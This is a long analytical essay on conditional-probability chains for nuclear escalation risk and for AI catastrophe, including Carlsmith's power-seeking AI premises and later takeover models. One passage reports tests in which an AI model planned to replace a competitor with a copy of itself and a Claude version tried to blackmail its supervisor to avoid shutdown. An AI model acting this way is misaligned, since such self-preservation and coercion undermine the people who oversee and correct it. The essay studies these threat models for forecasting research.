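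By 19 October Sempere already thought the estimate was out of date. Later that month the Swift Centre put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before the end of April 2023 at 4%, less than half its figure from three weeks earlier. It lowered the figure because Russia had shown that it was committed to fighting with conventional weapons.

Nobody can score the 9.6% or the 23% against that year's events, because both assumed that Russia had used a nuclear weapon, and it hadn't. One of the seven forecasters had worried about these steps in particular, feeling somewhat able to judge the war as it stood, but not a world in which the tradition of non-use had just ended and diplomacy had failed.

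### Six thresholds and the routes between them

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in March 2022 that he doubted anyone could estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. Two years later, Carnegie tested how far experts would agree. Its *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes the three one-day workshops, on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters.

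Each workshop considered four crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. In one, the United States and South Korea prepare to store American nuclear warheads at Kunsan Air Base. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, an allied strike kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at the base.

From there a crisis could pass five more thresholds, the last being a nuclear attack on a US state. The conditional probability p(m,n) is the chance that a crisis at threshold m goes next to threshold n. Participants had to estimate the probabilities of the five steps from one threshold to the next. They could also add estimates for any of the ten steps that skip thresholds, such as p(0,2), the chance that the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert before another hundred people have died.

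Suppose an expert gives these five steps 30%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 40%, in order, and adds a 10% branch from threshold 0 straight to 2. The crisis then has a 30% × 20% = 6% chance of reaching a nuclear alert by way of the hundred deaths and a 10% chance of reaching it directly, for a total of 16%. An alert has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, so the chance that the crisis stops at the alert is 16% × 90% = 14.4%.

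| Threshold | Chance of reaching it | Chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The opening crisis | 100% | 60% |
| 1. 100 more deaths | 30% | 24% |
| 2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert | 16% | 14.4% |
| 3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | 1.6% | 1.28% |
| 4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state | 0.13% | 0.13% |

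In general, if R(n) is the chance of reaching threshold n and R(0) is 1, then:

R(n) = R(0) × p(0,n) + R(1) × p(1,n) + … + R(n−1) × p(n−1,n)

The chance of stopping at n, which the researchers write as PTn, is R(n) multiplied by the chance of going no higher:

PTn = R(n) × [1 − p(n,n+1) − … − p(n,5)]

The last column of the table adds up to 100% because every crisis stops at some point. Its last three entries add up to 1.6%, the chance of a nuclear war. The branch, a shortcut near the bottom of the ladder, raises the chance of an attack on a US state from 0.05% to 0.13%.

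The method assumes that the next step depends only on the threshold a crisis has reached, not on how it got there, so an alert has the same chance of leading to nuclear use whether it came after 25 deaths or 125. Participants in the China workshop doubted a similar assumption. Some thought a single American strike that killed many Chinese people would be much more dangerous than a long exchange of small attacks with the same death toll.

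### How far the experts disagreed

For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state differed by a factor of 10^20. The researchers imagined the crisis happening once every second. An observer would then wait about 11 seconds for an all-out nuclear war by one participant's numbers, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

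Multiplication accounts for some of this spread. Someone who gives each of the five steps 10% gets a total of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1% gets one in ten billion. But a gap of twenty orders of magnitude, spread evenly over five steps, still requires a ten-thousandfold disagreement about each one. The Carnegie Endowment researchers add that the participants who gave the tiniest estimates probably all thought such an attack too unlikely to consider. They therefore also measured the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles, which still covered many orders of magnitude. It was too wide for them to tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous.

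They attribute the spread to deep disagreements about escalation, not to the forecasting method. This is only partly convincing, because by their own account some participants arrived without knowing what a conditional probability was, and some still struggled after practising. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, since in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records differed by seven orders of magnitude on the chance of dying in a nuclear attack on London within a month.

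The participants were also far surer of the route than they seemed in discussion, where they said it was very hard to predict how a crisis would escalate. There are 16 routes from the opening crisis to an attack on a US state. If all were equally likely, a crisis that ended in such an attack would have a 6% chance of having followed any given route. On average, the participants' estimates implied a 70–75% chance for a single favourite route.

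Participants disagreed about which route was most likely, and each crisis had between five and eight different favourites. In one of the North Korea crises, one participant was 99.999% sure that an attack on a US state would follow directly from the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after every threshold had been crossed in turn. A real crisis can follow only one route. If the participants had divided evenly among five favourites, at most a fifth of them could have been right, so they were overconfident as a group.

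Estimating the branches was optional, which the researchers accept may have favoured the route through every threshold. Anyone who skipped all the branches automatically gave that route 100%. However, among participants who used at least one branch, those who used more were no less sure of the route they considered most likely.

### After the first nuclear use

The workshop results are also relevant to the argument between Scoblic and Samotsvety. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use, less likely to stop after an American nuclear response, and least likely to reach a US state. Under that ordering, a nuclear war must have less than a one-in-three chance of reaching a US state.

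This favours the optimists less than it seems to, because the Carnegie Endowment counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, even a test over the sea. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a war to turn nuclear, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Scoblic's 65% applies only after NATO and Russia have fired nuclear weapons at each other and someone has died, when stopping would be much harder.

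Workshop participants disagreed about whether the original crisis would still matter after the first nuclear use. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop quite differently before that point and in exactly the same way afterwards. This participant thought the use of a nuclear weapon would change the situation so completely that its origins would no longer matter. Another expected three of the four to develop almost identically at first and then diverge. Across all the workshops, 18 of the 39 sets of answers ranked the three stopping points in the same order for every crisis, and the other 21 changed the order at least once.

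If how a war began doesn't affect escalation after the first nuclear use, an analyst can estimate the later steps once and use those estimates for every crisis. Otherwise, a dispute over Taiwan and an accident at sea need separate estimates for every step.

### Which steps offer the most risk reduction

The researchers then asked how much the chance of an attack on a US state would fall if a single p(m,n) were cut by 1% of its value. The largest reductions came from cutting the steps at the top of the ladder: from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from regional use to American use, and from an alert to regional use.

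A step's score is proportional to the share of the final risk that passes through it. In the invented example, every route passes through the top three steps, so cutting any of them by 1% reduces the final risk by 1%. The shortcut from the opening crisis to an alert carries 62.5% of the final risk, so a 1% cut there reduces it by 0.625%. The other 37.5% passes through the steps into and out of the hundred deaths, so a 1% cut to either reduces the final risk by 0.375%.

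The ranking therefore depends on which outcome the analyst wants to prevent. An analyst who wanted to prevent any nuclear use, not only an attack on the United States, would give no credit to steps that come after the first use. The scores also leave out how hard it is to reduce each step's probability. In the last two workshops, the Carnegie Endowment told participants which step scored highest by their own numbers and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled, especially when the step was near the top. The researchers thought most people recommended what they would have anyway, such as hotlines or missile defences.

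They found a more practical target near the bottom of the ladder. Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before a hundred people had died. Preventing early alerts scored fairly well, and analysts have past cases to study because alerts, unlike nuclear war, have happened several times.

The researchers regret giving each workshop a different pair of countries. If all three workshops had considered the same four crises, their answers would have been comparable, and it would be clearer which differences came from the participants and which from the crises. The researchers stand by their other choices but think some are worth testing. One was having the estimates cover the whole crisis, however long it lasted. Most forecasters would have given lower numbers for a fixed period of one year, while some nuclear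 experts, who expected a war to move quickly, would hardly have changed theirs. Another was that participants did not share their estimates during discussion. Sharing them might have narrowed the gaps between participants, though perhaps only because people felt pressure to conform.

### A US-China chain with one gate

*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025), written for the peace foundation PAX sapiens and the Swift Centre, reports estimates from twenty experts and forecasters. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030 at 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, and 1.1% if it doesn't. They voted such a deployment the most important risk factor, then chose eight events that might trigger one.

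If D is the chance of deployment, the law of total probability gives:

P(exchange) = D × 3.4% + (1 − D) × 1.1%

The table applies this formula to the published deployment figures.

| Event | Chance before 2030 | Chance of deployment if it happens | Recalculated risk of exchange | Published risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks Taiwan and takes control | 4.0% | 38% | 1.97% | 2.0% |
| China attacks Taiwan without taking control | 7.0% | 15% | 1.45% | 1.5% |
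| War between North and South Korea | 9.2% | 19% | 1.54% | 1.6% |
| Japan fights North Korea or China | 4% | 12% | 1.38% | 1.4% |
| China fights the Philippines | 11% | 8.9% | 1.30% | 1.3% |
| China seizes an outpost in the South China Sea | 15% | 8.6% | 1.30% | 1.3% |
| China drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.30% | 1.3% |
| China or the United States resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.30% | 1.3% |
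| China fights India | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.24% | 1.3% |

The small differences come from rounding. With 3.44% and 1.14% in place of 3.4% and 1.1%, the formula reproduces every published risk in the table. The technical appendix confirms that each event affects the chance of an exchange only by changing the chance of deployment.

In this model, if the United States deploys no nuclear weapons to the region, a war over Taiwan leaves the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1.1%, the same as in peacetime. That is very hard to believe. The United States can reach China with nuclear weapons based elsewhere. Hu and colleagues themselves describe how Chinese leaders might mistake conventional American strikes for an attack on their government or their nuclear command, and they cite analysts who think China might use small nuclear weapons to end a war it was losing. Both could happen without a deployment. In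 the appendix, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows only one route, and they warn against reading the results as stand-alone risk estimates.

In the model, the risk of an exchange given an attack on Taiwan is about 1.7%, averaged over whether China takes control. The participants' own total of 1.3% is compatible with any figure from 1.7% to about 12%. The risk would be about 12% if the entire 1.3% came from wars over Taiwan, because an attack has an 11% chance. The model's figure is at the low end because of how its designers connected the events, and nobody asked the participants directly how dangerous a war over Taiwan would be.

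Deployment also accounts for less of the danger than one would expect from its label as the "single most consequential risk amplifier". Even if deployment causes the extra risk rather than just accompanying it, ruling it out would lower the total only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Deployment is unlikely, so most of the risk comes from scenarios without it, as with the AI system that might copy itself.

The overall chance of deployment is unclear. Hu and colleagues state that a resumption of nuclear testing, or an end to China's no-first-use pledge, would more than double the chance of deployment. This is correct relative to 3.8%, their figure for a world without the event, since their figure with the event, 8.6%, is 2.3 times as high. But the headline figures of 1.3%, 3.4% and 1.1% imply an overall chance of about 8.7%, in which case the change in policy would make no difference. Rounding could explain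 the gap, because the three headline figures are compatible with an overall chance from about 4% to 13%.

The model's diagram also gives the overall chance of deployment as 6% when averaged over what happens to Taiwan, but 3.9% when averaged over whether China and India go to war. In a coherent model, these figures would be the same. They seem to differ because the model uses the 3.8% as the chance of deployment if there is no war over Taiwan, if there is no war in Korea, and so on, even though a year without one of these wars could still contain another.

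If 3.8% is the chance of deployment when none of the eight events happens, and the events' effects add together, the overall chance of deployment is nearly 10%. That would fit the headline figure of 1.3%, but a change in nuclear policy would then raise the chance of deployment by only about half.

The 1.3% total offers no independent check. The main text presents it as a result of the model, but according to the appendix, participants gave it at the start, before anyone had drawn the model. The appendix also calls it an unconditional forecast, although participants were to assume no major changes in policy or strategy. That assumption is a condition, and several of the eight events would violate it.

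A simple remedy for most of these problems would be to have the participants estimate the risk of a nuclear exchange in four situations: war over Taiwan with and without a deployment, and no such war with and without one. If the two estimates without a deployment were the same, the original model would be justified. If they differed, the model would need a direct link from the war to the nuclear exchange.

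## Published chains for AI catastrophe

The best-known chain for AI catastrophe dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He published a probability for every step, and more than thirty people have since answered the same questions, so anyone can recalculate the chain now that AI has advanced.

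### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

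| Premise, given the ones before it | Probability | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most jobs |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | Tests may expose the bad ones, and developers may limit what systems can do |
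| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt a response first |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | People may still contain the problem |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might create a good future |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

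Carlsmith knew the usual objections to many-step arguments, including the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

Carlsmith's estimates were also unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gives a much more precise figure, though he says he isn't confident that it is right. If estimates like these typically vary as much as Carlsmith's did, the decimal places in Robins's figure are meaningless.

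Carlsmith had a broader doubt about the whole story because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. He was also wary because the people he discussed it with most were unusually worried about AI.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers assessed the argument, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2022 Good Judgment, a company that runs a panel of superforecasters, asked 21 of them the same questions. They then discussed their answers, other superforecasters joined, and everyone could make a final revision in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' final medians beside the answers of Carlsmith and five of the reviewers. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are products of the others.

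| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six | If 1 and 2 are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 63 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 51 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7 | 21 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
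| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three premises are all true, compared with 21% from his own estimates. But if all three are true, his figures give a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs give 0.5%. The superforecasters accepted that safe systems might well be much harder to build, but they expected people to catch the failures before losing control.

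The biggest gap is at the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times the panel's. His probability for the sixth is 2.4 times the panel's, but that premise is partly an ethical judgment about how bad a future under AI control would be. If the panel had given it 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of its probabilities would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts about the distant future, where nobody has a proven record.

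Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Thorstad, a philosopher, gave almost the same probability that someone could build APS systems by 2070, and both gave 98% to the last premise, but the products of their estimates differ by a factor of about two million. The third premise contributes a factor of 750 to this gap and the fifth a factor of 190, so better forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive would not help settle the disagreement. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that people would lose control permanently. Kokotajlo thought the world might get no useful warning and would respond badly if it did get one.

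Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% implied by his probabilities for the individual steps. He was one of the reviewers who thought that using so many stages would lower the final estimate.

### How the superforecasters arrived at 1%

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their reported risk of catastrophe is 1%. Good Judgment got the 1% by taking the median of the forecasters' answers to a separate question about the overall risk.

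The two figures could differ even if every forecaster were perfectly consistent. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Second person | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Third person | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, while the median of the three products is 18%. The medians at different steps may come from different people, so a chain of medians may not reflect any one person's view.

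The error can also go the other way, as it did in the superforecasters' first answers from 2022. Twenty of the 21 gave a figure for every premise. Multiplying their median answers for each premise gives 1.0%, but multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median gives 0.14%. Many of them thought the catastrophe very unlikely, but they doubted different premises. One gave the fourth premise a 0.001% chance, and another gave the fifth a 0.1% chance. Taking the median at each step discarded both figures.

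Some forecasters were also inconsistent. One, whose six answers multiply to 0.007%, put the overall risk at 5%. Another gave 15% overall and steps that multiply to 0.4%. They may have been thinking of routes outside the six premises, or may not have believed their answers to the steps. The 2023 medians alone can't show how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% came from inconsistency and how much from the way medians work.

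The average of the twenty products from 2022 is 1.5%, about ten times their median, and one forecaster's 16% accounts for more than half of it. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages like this are misleading when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The ordinary average of the same estimates was about 9.7%.

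By the law of total probability, someone who finds the plausible views of AI equally credible should use the ordinary average of their risk estimates, even if Bates is right that most of those views imply a low risk. A single answer can also decide the geometric mean: one of the twenty superforecasters gave the fifth premise a 0% chance, which alone would make the panel's geometric mean zero.

### If the first two premises are met

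If the first two premises are true, Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 10%, and the superforecasters' medians imply about 0.3%. Dividing the superforecasters' direct answer of 1% by their estimates for the first two premises (80% × 90%) gives 1.4%. They also estimated a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will lose control of AI and consequently go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. This estimate covers 130 more years and more general systems, but it suggests that 0.3% understates their concern.

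The order of the reviewers also changes. The estimate from Wallace, a philosopher of physics, is low, at 1.7%, mainly because he thought APS systems would probably not be feasible by 2070. If the first two premises are met, his figures imply 21%, twice Carlsmith's figure under the same condition. Aschenbrenner gave the first premise a probability of only 25%, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists a forecast of 2027 for transformative AI, citing his 2024 work. It defines transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Raising his 25% to 100% and keeping his other estimates the same would increase his overall probability from 0.5% to 2.1%.

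The first premise, as Carlsmith worded it, is probably true as of December 2026. It requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and AI now does so in parts of mathematics and programming. Developers also sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

Forecasting, which matters in business and political strategy, provides weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system ranks above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. An AI system could also match the median superforecaster without beating the best ones.

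The third property, strategic awareness, is harder to establish. In a reply to critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe tests in which one AI model planned to replace a competitor with a copy of itself and a version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These models could connect staying in control with achieving their goals. But the researchers had set up the situations, and the tests don't show how well a model would understand its position in the real world.

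The second premise looks safer. Carlsmith's main doubt was that specialised systems might do most jobs without planning, but AI companies have invested heavily in general-purpose agents. The remaining uncertainty about the two premises makes little difference to the total. With Carlsmith's other figures, probabilities of 90% for the first premise and 95% for the second give a total of 8.4%, compared with 9.9% if both were certain.

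A larger problem is that Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is an average over all possible APS arrival dates before 2070. When giving that figure, he noted that fifty years was a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives, but researchers would have far less time if the systems arrived after five years.

Suppose the risk is 20% if APS systems arrive before 2030 and 7.5% if they arrive later, and that if they arrive at all, there is a one-in-five chance they arrive early. The average risk is then 20% × 20% + 80% × 7.5% = 10%, which matches Carlsmith's figure. But someone who learns that the systems arrived in 2026 should estimate the risk at 20%. Changing only the first two premises to 100% would give 10%, half the correct figure.

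An early arrival also leaves more than forty years before 2070 in which the later steps could happen. But researchers can now study real systems instead of imagined ones. They found the blackmail in a test, and Carlsmith had expected tests to reveal many such problems. No AI system has yet caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The early date is therefore a reason to re-estimate every later step, and some of those estimates could fall.

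### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain to estimate when AI will transform the economy. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot bodies. The last column gives a judgement of how each step looks in December 2026.

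| Step, given the ones before it | Their figure | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Looks too low |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Looks too low for computer work, open for physical skills |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Looks too low for computer work |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Open |
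| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Untested |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Untested |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Untested |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Untested |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they consider two ways it could be unfair. The first is that it might leave out other routes to the same result. They reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. This is mostly convincing, because several of the steps restate parts of the definition. For example, AI that costs $100 an hour is not transformative AGI by their standard, however it was developed.

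The other possible mistake is to use unconditional probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided it, and for several steps they did. They expect chip factories to be built much faster if AGI is close, but they also expect more wars and tighter regulation, because AGI would threaten people's jobs and the power of rival states. Conditioning therefore raised some of their figures and lowered others.

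The 16% for running costs is less convincing. They estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computing as the brain. Computers in 2023 were, by their estimate, about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expected at most a hundredfold improvement within fifteen years. But the 16% assumes that researchers have already found the algorithms and a fast way to train them. Researchers can hardly develop a system they can't afford to run, so success at the first two steps is evidence that AGI needs less computing than a comparison with the brain suggests.

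That is roughly what happened with computer work. For many tasks that AI can do well, an hour's worth of human work now costs far less than $25 when AI does it. It doesn't follow that the same will be true of nearly all work, including nursing and plumbing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that impressive demonstrations can come long before reliable performance, and they listed decades of failed predictions about self-driving cars as evidence. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but people still do nearly all the driving.

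Treating the first three steps as already met raises the total from 0.4% to 10%. Giving them probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% instead raises it to 4.5%. In either case, "less than 1%" no longer looks right, but an estimate well below 50% could still be reasonable for anyone who accepts the other seven probabilities. The probabilities in a ten-step chain need to average about 79% for the total to reach 10%.

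The uneventful years since 2023 provide little evidence about the four untested steps. If the risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the period to 2043, three and a half years without one would raise the estimated chance of avoiding it only from 70% to about 75%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most of the risk to come as AGI gets close, so the increase should be even smaller.

Carlsmith disagrees less with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about AI progress than their headline estimates suggest. An AI that was as intelligent as a person and could advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, but needed enormous computing power, could easily meet Carlsmith's first premise without counting as transformative AGI for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They also point out that a single act, such as designing a virus to wipe out humanity, would not depend on cheap labour or versatile AI. Catastrophe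 therefore doesn't require transformative AGI, so a low probability of transformative AGI by 2043 doesn't imply an equally low risk of catastrophe.

### Chains from 2025 and 2026

Growiec and Prettner, two economists, revised their paper in April 2026. Their chain has four probabilities and two routes to "doom", by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

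Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It then has probability p₂ of taking over the most important decisions, with people no longer able to interfere. Its goals have probability p₃ of conflicting with human flourishing. If they don't conflict, the AI still has probability p₄ of being unable to correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. For example, an AI might pursue rapid growth that everyone wanted at first and refuse to stop when the side effects became deadly.

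If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. With 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the total is 20%, but more than half of it comes from the second route. The arrival of transformative AI would double the 18.75% estimate to 37.5% but leave the 20% estimate unchanged, because that estimate already assumes it. Growiec and Prettner match such sets of probabilities to well-known people's published estimates, but they stress that the probabilities for the steps are their own illustrations.

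Growiec and Prettner disagree with Carlsmith mainly about why people would lose control. In his chain, AI systems take power because their goals are wrong. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to make companies and governments hand over decisions even to well-behaved AI, since slow human decisions would put them at a disadvantage. They also assume that a takeover by AI with the wrong goals always ends in doom. Carlsmith's chain allows more chances to recover after AI systems start to seek power, but it doesn't include catastrophes from AI that starts out with the right goals. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, though they acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk.

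Tests of real AI systems could provide evidence for some of these steps, but they don't yet produce probabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for three factors to measure how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. Its claim to predict that risk rests on a correlation of 0.57 in 400 simulated cases. A score like this might help a developer decide which system to examine first, but it can't replace Carlsmith's 65% or 40%, because nobody knows how often a given score is followed by disaster outside a simulation.

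*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) calculates the probability of doom from four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, it might not have the goal of destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that does. The probability of doom is the probability that the first story fails, multiplied by the probability of each later story failing given that all earlier ones failed.

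Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, arrives at a 6% risk. A 1% risk requires a 68% chance for each story, and a 0.1% risk requires 82%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident. However, they consider a period of a few thousand years, so a high risk by their method may be compatible with a much lower risk by 2070.

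The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the four stories leave out at least one way to survive, in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. Dung therefore treats a risk estimate based on a list of ways to survive as an upper limit, and one based on a list of routes to disaster, such as Carlsmith's, as a lower limit.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and say it would be surprising if the real reason were one nobody had thought of. But people know why guests skip parties because it has happened so often, whereas nobody has yet seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI. The limits also depend on the numbers in each list. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower limit only for someone who accepts his six figures, and Thorstad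 disagrees with them, giving the third premise a 0.1% chance.

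## Why conditional estimates for AI threats are hard to compute

David Thorstad gave Carlsmith's third premise a 0.1% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 75%. Insurers who disagreed this much about floods could check past records, but AI forecasters have no such records for the later steps in their chains. They also often disagree about what the steps are.

### Steps that have never happened

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster before one had occurred. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that divided such disasters into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, works well when the smaller failures are common enough to count, as pump and valve failures are.

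To estimate AI risk, forecasters have looked for comparable past events to count, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, or accidents that caused mass deaths. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all of these comparisons because none of them helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

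Researchers can measure some early steps in a chain. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. But estimating the risk of nuclear war also requires the probability that leaders would follow such advice, which the simulations don't measure. Analysts usually fill such gaps with expert judgement, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the limits of that judgement for advanced AI as underexplored.

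In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and point out that validating a model of catastrophes requires comparing it with real ones, which the model is meant to help prevent. A partial remedy is to vary each input to find those that barely affect the result, since errors in them do little harm. This helps with models that contain many routes to disaster. In a single chain, however, every step matters, because halving any one probability halves the final probability.

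Lohn suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. If three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star, judging by those three, is one in three. The true chance could be anywhere from one in six, if the hidden sides are all blank, to four in six, if they all have stars. The lower bound is called the "belief" and the upper bound the "plausibility". Similarly, a forecaster's 25% estimate for an AI catastrophe could rest on strong evidence, with belief and plausibility both at 25%, or on almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

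The distinction is useful because a forecaster with almost no evidence should be ready to change the estimate a lot when some arrives. But a government can't work out how much to spend on safety from a range of 0.1% to 99.7%, so officials will still have to pick a number or make decisions that imply one.

### Possibilities missing from the list

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes two kinds of uncertainty that a probability chain doesn't show. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the analyst has listed all the relevant possibilities. Option uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of a choice, even one the analyst has listed.

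Cappelen and colleagues describe four survival stories, which put the risk of doom at 6.25% if each has a 50% chance. They suggested adding a fifth story to cover any other way of surviving. If that also gets 50%, the risk falls to 3.1%. But if someone then discovers that the fifth story is really four separate ones and gives each of them 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning the fifth story a probability, or even a range, and so probably no basis for assigning one to doom.

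Lowering the risk estimate from 6.25% to 0.39% to account for unknown ways of surviving goes too far. If an analyst gave all the unknown ways a combined 50% chance and four of them are then discovered, the analyst should divide that 50% among the four, unless the discovery is itself a reason for optimism. The 0.39% figure requires a 94% chance that something nobody has thought of would save humanity after every known safeguard had failed. If that chance is between 10% and 50%, the risk is between 3.1% and 5.6%. An analyst can publish the 6.25% estimate together with that range.

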